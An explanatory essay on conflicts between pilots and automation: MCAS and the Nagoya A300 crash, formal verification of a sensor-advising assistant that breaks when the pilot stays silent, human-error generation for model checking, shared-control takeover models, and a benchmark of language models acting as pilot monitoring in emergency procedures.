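Action conflicts are the most promising kind to measure, because flight recorders store control positions. At Nagoya the autopilot controlled the stabiliser and the pilots controlled the elevators, so one crude measure of the conflict is the angle between the two. This angle rose as the conflict grew, from 8.8 degrees when the autopilots engaged to 20.8 degrees by 11:14:37. However, it was already 5.6 degrees on the normal approach, before there was any conflict. The measure also treats a degree of stabiliser as equal to a degree of elevator.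 And the angle went on rising to 26.4 degrees after the autopilots were off, when only the pilots were acting but the stabiliser was still where the autopilots had left it.

On Lion Air 610 the problem is the reverse. MCAS and the pilots were usually trimming in turn, so comparing their commands at any one moment gives much the same result in the final minute as in the five minutes before. The danger came from the accumulated trim, which was 23 seconds nose-down against ten nose-up. A useful measure would have to add up the commands over time and compare the total with what the elevators can still counter.

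### Whether a formal analysis could have warned

*A Promise Theoretic Account of the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm Affair* (2020) formally models the aircraft as a set of agents that make promises to one another, such as a sensor's promise to supply data. It argues that this analysis would have immediately revealed a problem with the software, because two sensors promised data and the software accepted it from only one. The point about the design is fair, but the paper makes it after both accidents, and an engineer could have seen the same problem in a wiring diagram. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes the Indonesian investigators, who reached the same conclusion about the single sensor without promise theory.

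*Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm* (2020) examines why the 737 MAX had MCAS. It sets out propositions about whether regulators would certify the aircraft without the software. It describes as very plausible the claim that MCAS was not meant to prevent stalls, mainly because Boeing had said so repeatedly. The purpose matters because engineers can only verify software against a statement of what it is for.

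A small state machine shows what a search of the MCAS rules could have found. Suppose the stabiliser starts at 5 units, each MCAS activation subtracts 2.5, and the elevators cannot hold the nose up below 1 unit. MCAS can activate again after the pilot has stopped trimming, as it did on the Ethiopian flight. The invariant is that the stabiliser never goes below 1 unit. The 2.5 units match the first MCAS activation on that flight, but the other figures are invented.

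| Sensor | Pilot trims back | Stabiliser, units | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Not needed, as the angle falls and MCAS stops | 5, 2.5 | Holds |
| Stuck too high | 2.5 units each time | 5, 2.5, 5, 2.5 and so on | Holds |
| Stuck too high | 0.5 units each time | 5, 2.5, 3, 0.5 | Broken |

A model checker would find the last sequence at once, but only if the analyst had allowed for both a faulty sensor and a pilot who trims too little, neither of which is part of the MCAS software. An analyst who followed the certification assumptions would have modelled a pilot who responds promptly and fully, as the Lion Air captain did 21 times, and the search would have found no error. A check of Degani's speed incident would likewise miss the error if the analyst took the user model from an accurate manual.

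The forces on the column are harder to check. *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System*, published before the accidents, started from 88 requirements for the guidance and control system of a simulated aircraft and used Boeing 737 training materials to turn them into properties a program could check. It did not study MCAS, and it reports that its tools were better suited to mode logic and simple questions of controllability. Whether two pilots can hold a column at 94 pounds for two and a half minutes depends on aerodynamics and on the pilots, so an analyst would need test results to set a realistic limit in the model.

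*Software is infrastructure* makes a more modest claim, that formal methods could have helped to specify how MCAS should handle redundant sensors, failures and its interface with pilots. It adds that Boeing would also have needed a stronger safety culture. The history of the A300 supports that condition. Before the Nagoya accident, three crews had already experienced the autopilot and pilot moving the stabiliser and elevators in opposite directions, and Airbus had designed a modification that would have helped at Nagoya. The airline had received it nine months before the accident but had not yet installed it.

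## The sensor assistant and the pilot who did not answer

On the 737 MAX, MCAS acted on one sensor's reading without asking the pilots whether they believed it. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that compares three sensors and, when one looks unreliable, asks the pilot to agree or disagree. It also learns from the answers which alerts the pilot wants. The researchers first modelled a pilot who always answers. They then modelled one who says nothing and, using a search, found that the aircraft could go on using a sensor that the assistant had already judged unreliable.

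### Three sensors and one question

The assistant is for urban air mobility, meaning short flights in small aircraft over cities, where tall buildings can disturb GPS signals. The aircraft also has a lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and an inertial measurement unit, which tracks the aircraft's own movements. The assistant compares the positions from the three sensors in pairs. If the GPS position disagrees with the other two, the assistant treats the GPS as faulty. This works only if the other two are more accurate than the GPS at that moment, which the researchers assume but admit may not always be true.

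The assistant sorts the size of a sensor's error into four ranges.

| Error range | Does the assistant alert the pilot? |
|---|---|
| Normal | Never |
| Level 1 | Depends on what it has learned about the pilot |
| Level 2 | Depends on what it has learned about the pilot |
| Safety | Always |

A map shows the position given by each sensor. A bar beside it is red for the ranges in which the assistant will give an alert and green for the others, so the pilot can see what the assistant has learned. Accepting an alert makes similar alerts more likely, and rejecting it makes them less likely.

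### A contract for the pilot

Ganeriwala and colleagues described the system's components in AADL, a language for designing embedded computer systems. They then used a tool called AGREE to give each component a contract, which lists what the component assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. AGREE checks whether the contracts together imply a requirement on the whole system. The method can handle large systems because AGREE does not have to search the inner workings of every component at once, but the proof is reliable only if the contracts describe the components accurately.

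The pilot is one of the components, and its contract includes answering an alert within a set time. Engineers cannot test a pilot against a contract and correct any failure, as they can with software. The check therefore assumes an idealised pilot, as do the MD-88 searches in which the pilot never forgets.

The most important requirement concerns an unreliable sensor that is still in use. At least one of three conditions must then be true:

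- the pilot disagreed with the assistant's assessment;
- the sensor has only just become unreliable, in the current time step;
- no reliable sensor was available in the previous time step.

The researchers then used AMASE, an extension of AGREE that adds faults to a model, to simulate a pilot who does not answer an alert. Two requirements failed. One stated only that the pilot answers, so it was bound to fail. The other, on unreliable sensors, failed in two steps.

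| | Step 0 | Step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor in use | 1 | 1 |
| Its error range | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| Assistant's assessment of it | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Was it reliable one step earlier? | Yes | No |
| Sensor recommended one step earlier | 1 | 2 |
| Pilot's answer | None | None |
| Requirement | Holds | Broken |

At step 0, sensor 1 has just become unreliable, so the requirement allows it to stay in use. The model fills in the "one step earlier" values by convention because there is no earlier step. The assistant recommends sensor 2, which is reliable. At step 1, the error has grown, the pilot has not disagreed, and sensor 2 could have taken over, but sensor 1 is still in use.

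Under the requirement, the system has reason to keep the bad sensor only if the pilot disagrees, but in the counterexample it also keeps the sensor when the pilot says nothing. This is not a conflict by the definition that Pizziol and colleagues use, because the pilot takes no action. The aircraft is in danger because the assistant is waiting for a decision that nobody makes. The result is the same whether the pilot has missed the alert or has seen it and is busy or undecided. The awareness token in a Petri net represents only a pilot who has missed something.

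### The five-second rule

In the extended design, the assistant can change sensors by itself if the pilot does not respond within five seconds, but only if the error is "within a safety threshold". The paper uses a similar phrase elsewhere for the most serious range of errors. If the phrase means the same here, the rule does not cover the counterexample, in which the errors are at levels 1 and 2. If it means that the error is small enough to be safe, the rule covers the counterexample but not the largest errors, for which a change of sensor is most urgent. Ganeriwala and colleagues do not report a second search with the rule added, which would have required them to choose one meaning.

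Five seconds is also a short time for a pilot to respond. Half of the pilots in the experiment by Pizziol and colleagues needed at least 18 seconds to act after the autopilot disconnected. The assistant would often change sensors while such a pilot was still working out what had happened. This helps if the assistant is right, but if the other two sensors are wrong, the pilot has to notice the change and reverse it. The design is supposed to leave the final decision to the pilot, but the assistant acts first if the pilot takes more than five seconds to decide.

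The assistant's learning could cause the same problem in another way. If a pilot rejects several level 2 alerts, the assistant learns to stop giving them, and the pilot then has no question to answer. The formal model includes the messages that make this learning possible, but not how the pilot's answers change later alerts. The search therefore could not show whether a pilot might train the assistant to stop giving alerts about a sensor that it should replace.

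### From the model to a flight simulator

The researchers next built the assistant in Soar, a program that imitates human reasoning by choosing among rules, and connected it to the flight simulator X-Plane. Soar can also learn by reinforcement, coming to prefer choices that have earned rewards. In each learning trial, the researchers introduced a random sensor error, and the assistant decided whether to give an alert. It scored +1 if the decision matched the pilot's preference and −1 if it did not.

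The pilot was a script set to prefer a warning whenever the error reached 9, the start of level 2. Ganeriwala and colleagues conclude that the assistant learned the pilot's preferences, but their figures are hard to reconcile. Their table lists a preference for warnings about small lidar errors but not about small errors in the inertial unit. The scores they quote indicate the opposite, with 0.95 for warning about small inertial errors and −1.00 for warning about small lidar errors. The table also lists a preference for a warning about a level 1 GPS error but not about a larger, level 2 one, which contradicts the script.

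In further runs without pilot input, the assistant changed sensors by itself when necessary. The paper does not report how many runs there were or how often the assistant chose correctly. The simulation added learning and a moving aircraft to the formal model, but its pilot was no more realistic, because it was a script that did not hesitate, misread the map or press the wrong button.

### Generating the pilot's mistakes

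The researchers found the problem with silence because they thought of a silent pilot and wrote that fault into the model. *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2012) describes a method meant to find errors that analysts have not thought of. It starts with a task model, which breaks a job into activities and single actions and states when each should happen. Human factors engineers often write such models anyway when they design procedures and training. The analyst also supplies a model of the machine, a safety property and the maximum number of errors to consider. A program adds the errors to the task model, and a model checker tests whether the property still holds.

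The errors come from the psychologist Erik Hollnagel's list of nine ways a single action can depart from a plan. The method generates five of them: leaving out an action, jumping ahead, jumping back, repeating an action and adding one that is not in the plan. The other four are starting or finishing an action too early or too late. The method can therefore represent a pilot who never answers the sensor assistant or who presses the wrong button, but not one who presses the right button after six seconds.

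Bolton and colleagues tested the method on a radiation therapy machine. They found one potential problem resulting from a generated error, and a design change that prevented it. The method's main weakness is the size of the search. Bolton and Bass report in *Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models* that both the number of states and the checking time grow exponentially as the analyst allows more errors. In a hypothetical procedure with ten steps, where a person can go wrong in four ways at each, there are 40 ways to make one error and 720 ways to make errors at two steps.

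| Maximum number of errors | Possible sequences |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 41 |
| 2 | 761 |
| 3 | 8,441 |

Real mistakes often affect more than one action. A pilot who is interrupted may skip an entire checklist, which the 2012 method must represent as many separate omissions. Bolton and Bass therefore generate errors at the level of whole activities. In their task models, each activity has conditions for starting, repeating and finishing. They model a lapse of attention as a person acting as if one of these conditions were true when it is false, or the reverse. The activity can then be skipped, repeated unnecessarily or started at the wrong time. Each lapse counts as one error, however many actions it affects.

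The sensor assistant would be a simple case for this method. The activity "answer the alert" should start when an alert appears and finish when the pilot has agreed or disagreed. A single omission takes the activity straight from "ready" to "done" without an answer, which is the fault that Ganeriwala and colleagues wrote by hand. The program would also generate a pilot who answers when there is no alert, or who answers twice. Bolton and Bass used the method on a pump that lets hospital patients give themselves pain medication. They found a problem with programming the pump and then compared several solutions.

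An analyst could avoid task models by letting the modelled person press any button at any time. This finds every dangerous sequence, but as Bolton and colleagues point out, the result is of little use when the person can always cause an accident, as a pilot can. It also doesn't show what the person was trying to do. The opposite approach is to model the person's thinking, so that errors follow from goals and beliefs. This can explain why the person makes a mistake, but it misses any mistake whose cause is not in the model.

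None of these searches shows how likely an error is, so a forgotten answer and a bizarre series of button presses count equally as counterexamples. *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior* (Bolton, Zheng and Kang) addresses this by adding probabilities to the task models, but an analyst then needs realistic probabilities for the job in question.

### Pilots who believe the wrong thing

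A pilot may also answer promptly and be wrong. Wang and Pinto describe work that represents belief in modal logic, a notation that can distinguish what is true from what somebody believes. One group applied it to the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 and reproduced the finding that, just before the crash, the pilots did not believe any of the signals on their displays. Others used the same accident to show how a pilot can be ignorant of the aircraft's state and unaware of that ignorance. Such a pilot would have no reason to hesitate before pressing "disagree".

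These logics usually treat people as better reasoners than they are. In the standard versions, somebody who knows a set of facts also knows everything that follows from them. Most of the pilots in the halted descent did not reason this well about the autopilot's rules. Researchers have proposed weaker logics without this assumption, but according to Wang and Pinto, little work has applied them to human operators and few tools support them.

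### Pairing a search with a simulation

Model checkers are also poorly suited to the continuous motion of an aircraft. This matters because whether an automatic mode change surprises a pilot can depend on the aircraft's speed and its distance from the target altitude. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) therefore combines model checking with a simulation of interacting agents that includes both continuous motion and sudden events. It examines Tarom flight 381, the Airbus A310 that stalled near Paris-Orly in 1994 after its speed protection changed the autopilot's mode.

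The method takes a description of the speed protection logic and an account of what pilots expect from it, and outputs situations in which the two differ. A year later, Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2014), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Human Performance Simulation*, reported that model checking and simulation had both found the surprise from the 1994 flight, and that simulation had also found others connected with the same logic.

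Simulation found more than model checking, although it is less thorough. When analysts simplify the aircraft's motion for a model checker, they may remove the details that cause a surprise. A simulation keeps those details but runs only the situations that somebody has chosen, so not finding a surprise in one is weak evidence that none exists. The study's main weakness is that it rests on one incident whose cause the researchers already knew. Most of the work on the MD-88 has the same limitation.

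The two methods would complement each other well for the sensor assistant. The search has shown that the pilot's silence is dangerous. A simulation could show how far the aircraft drifts towards a building during five seconds of silence, given its speed, the wind and the size of the sensor's error.

### Learning the human model from a simulated driver

All these methods require someone to write the model of the human. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) instead derive it automatically from ACT-R, a program that simulates human perception, memory and decisions in cycles of about 50 milliseconds. Their example is a driver following another car on a single-lane road, but they intend the method for any system in which a person and automation share control, and mention flight control as an example.

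ACT-R is too complicated for a model checker to search directly, so a learning program tests the simulated driver and builds a state machine from its responses. Each input is a sequence of headways. A headway is the time the car would need to cover the gap to the car in front, and the researchers divide it into four levels. In one test, the program gives the driver levels 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1, and the driver ends by braking with an acceleration of −2. If two sequences lead to the same responses in every later test, the program treats them as leading to the same state. It then compares the state machine with the driver on random sequences and corrects the machine whenever they differ.

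The resulting driver model had 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each headway level in each state. Hajnorouzi and colleagues then treated driving as a game between the automation and everything it does not control, including the driver. They used a program called UPPAAL to search for a strategy with which the automation always wins, meaning the car never hits the one in front on the way to its destination. They found one with three modes.

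| Mode | Condition | What the automation does |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | No risk | Accepts the driver's choice |
| Advisory | Low risk | Gives a hint, so that the driver reconsiders |
| Intervention | High risk | Overrides the driver and brakes |

In one recorded moment, the simulated driver chose to accelerate at +2 when close behind the other car, and the automation applied −1 instead. This is a computable version of Inagaki's idea of situation-dependent authority. Unlike the sensor assistant with its five-second rule, the automation acts when the danger requires it, regardless of how much time has passed.

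The guarantee applies only to drivers who behave like the learned model. That model always responds the same way to a given sequence of headways, whereas a real driver may brake one day and glance at a phone the next. The researchers also added the timing by hand. They planned to test the strategy against the full ACT-R driver and correct the learned model wherever it failed, but they did not make these corrections in the study, which had no human participants.

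In the paper's printed example, the automation spent three moments entirely in nominal mode. In two of them, the acceleration applied to the car differed from the one the driver had chosen, although the strategy is supposed to accept the driver's choice unchanged. A delay between choosing and applying an acceleration might explain this, but the paper does not discuss it.

### Taking over a damaged aircraft

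Control engineers represent a pilot differently, as an equation that turns what the pilot perceives into movements of the controls. The usual equations describe a pilot flying an aircraft that is working normally, and may fail when the aircraft's behaviour suddenly changes. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* uses a model of when a pilot notices such a change and takes over.

The model's input is the capacity for manoeuvre, which measures how much further a control surface can move before reaching its limit. If u is the surface's present position and u_max its limit, the capacity is

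c = 1 − |u| / u_max.

The capacity is 1 when the surface is in its neutral position and 0 when the surface can go no further. The modelled pilot takes over when the capacity's smoothed rate of change is at least three standard deviations from its normal average.

At Nagoya, the capacity for manoeuvre, unlike the angle between the two surfaces, would have shown how close the pilots were to losing control of the pitch. They were using up the elevators' travel to counter the stabiliser. If the limit was 14.1 degrees, the largest nose-down angle in the recorded data given earlier, the elevators had 75 percent of their capacity left when the crew engaged the autopilots, 40 percent when the stabiliser reached its full nose-up position 19 seconds later, and none by the time the captain took over.

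In a test of the model, 15 people had to keep a simulated aircraft's nose on a moving target. The autopilot flew at first. After 50 seconds the aircraft became slower to respond, and a sound told the participant to take over either immediately, 1.1 seconds later (the delay the model recommended), or 5.5 seconds later. The table gives the average tracking error and how much the error increased from the ten seconds before the change to the ten seconds after it.

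| When the sound came | Tracking error | Increase around the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 354 | 82 |
| After 1.1 seconds, as the model recommended | 348 | 26 |
| After 5.5 seconds | 383 | 216 |
| Never, autopilot alone | 478 | – |

Taking over at the recommended time reduced the error by 27 percent compared with the autopilot alone. It also gave the smoothest transfer, although the overall error was not clearly smaller than with an immediate takeover. In a test of a milder failure with only three participants, the timing made little difference to the smoothness of the transfer.

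The experiment tested when a pilot should take over, but not whether pilots would notice the problem by themselves. The participants were waiting for a sound that told them exactly what to do, and they responded in about one second. Most were students, and they used a laptop and a joystick. In the experiment by Pizziol and colleagues, the pilots who failed to notice the unwanted climb had no such signal. The pilot who ignores the sensor assistant has received a signal but has not responded to it.

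In a second experiment, ten of the participants supervised an autopilot that stayed in control throughout. The simulated aircraft's control surfaces lost 80 percent of their effectiveness and later 85 percent. After each failure, the participant used a lever to choose how far the autopilot should relax its demands to keep the surfaces away from their limits. Together, the participant and autopilot followed the target altitude better than three autopilots working alone. They did better still when the autopilot also received an estimate of the damage. The paper attributes this estimate to a "situation aware" pilot, but it came from the computer. The experiment therefore shows that good information from a supervisor would help, but leaves open whether a pilot could supply it.

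### A language model in the other seat

The sensor assistant makes one kind of decision, but large language models can in principle work through a whole emergency procedure. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well they do it. An airliner's crew has a pilot flying, who controls the flight path, and a pilot monitoring, who watches the aircraft's systems and operates most of the switches. In the test, a language model acts as the pilot monitoring in a simulated light aircraft, either a single-engine Cessna 172S or a twin-engine Piper PA-44.

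The simulated cockpit is a state machine. The model can read instruments and set switches, but hidden facts, such as whether an engine is on fire, change only when it has carried out the necessary actions. The 73 tasks include engine failures, fires and faulty alternators, and contain 259 safety constraints taken from the aircraft's handbooks. Some forbid an action entirely, such as shutting down the working engine. Some forbid an action only in certain conditions, such as opening the vents before a fire is out. Others require an action early, such as setting the best gliding speed after an engine failure.

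If a model does something unsafe, the cockpit carries out the action without comment and records a violation, which remains even if the model corrects the action later. A run succeeds only if the model reaches every goal and breaks no constraint. Yuan and colleagues ran 12 models three times on every task, for a total of 2,628 runs. These are the results for the best five models and the weakest.

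| Model | Successful runs | Runs without a safety violation | Tasks completed in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 72.6% | 97.3% | 53.4% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 59.4% | 99.5% | 42.5% |
| qwen3.7-max | 58.9% | 90.4% | 50.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 96.3% | 41.1% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 46.1% | 96.8% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12.3% | 79.9% | 2.7% |

In two-thirds of the failed runs, the model dealt with the main danger but omitted another part of the procedure. Models often left out a step that they had performed in another run of the same task, so ignorance cannot fully explain the omissions. Bolton's task models generate these same errors for human operators. However, the models tested had no handbook or checklist, which makes the test harder than the job of a real pilot with a checklist at hand.

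Some of the failures resemble mode confusion. During an electrical fire, deepseek-v4-pro left the standby battery on, so the fire kept burning. The warning stayed lit, but the model wrote that it "might just stay lit until we reset things", opened the vents and restored the power. It misjudged the aircraft's state and explained away the warning, much as the pilots in the halted descent decided that a working autopilot had failed. Nine of the 12 models failed every electrical fire task.

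The benchmark therefore tests whether a model's picture of the aircraft agrees with the instruments and whether its actions follow the handbook. It also covers some actions that would put the model in conflict with the pilot flying. For example, if the model shuts down the working engine, it removes the thrust the pilot needs to stay in the air, and the benchmark records a violation.

It does not test how the captain and the model would settle a disagreement. The captain, who is the pilot flying, gives one instruction at the start and never intervenes after that. The model's instructions include "Do not ask the captain clarifying questions". The captain cannot object to an action, give a mistaken order or change the plan. The two never compete for the same control, because the captain handles the flight path and the model handles the systems.

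When an alternator fails in the Cessna, the handbook requires the crew to switch off one of the two circuits that power the radios and navigation equipment. All four models whose reasoning the researchers examined made the mistake of leaving it on in some runs, because they considered the equipment essential. A captain might want it on for the same reason. The benchmark counts the model's decision as a failure, but it cannot show whether a model that knew the correct procedure would follow the handbook, obey the captain or point out that the two conflict.

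The benchmark also omits the situation that the sensor assistant could not handle. The benchmark's captain is silent too, but the model never has to wait for an answer. To test this, Yuan and colleagues could add a scripted captain who sometimes agrees, sometimes disagrees and sometimes says nothing, and let the model ask before it shuts down an engine. The cockpit already records every action in order, so the record could show whether the model acted without an answer it needed or waited too long for one.
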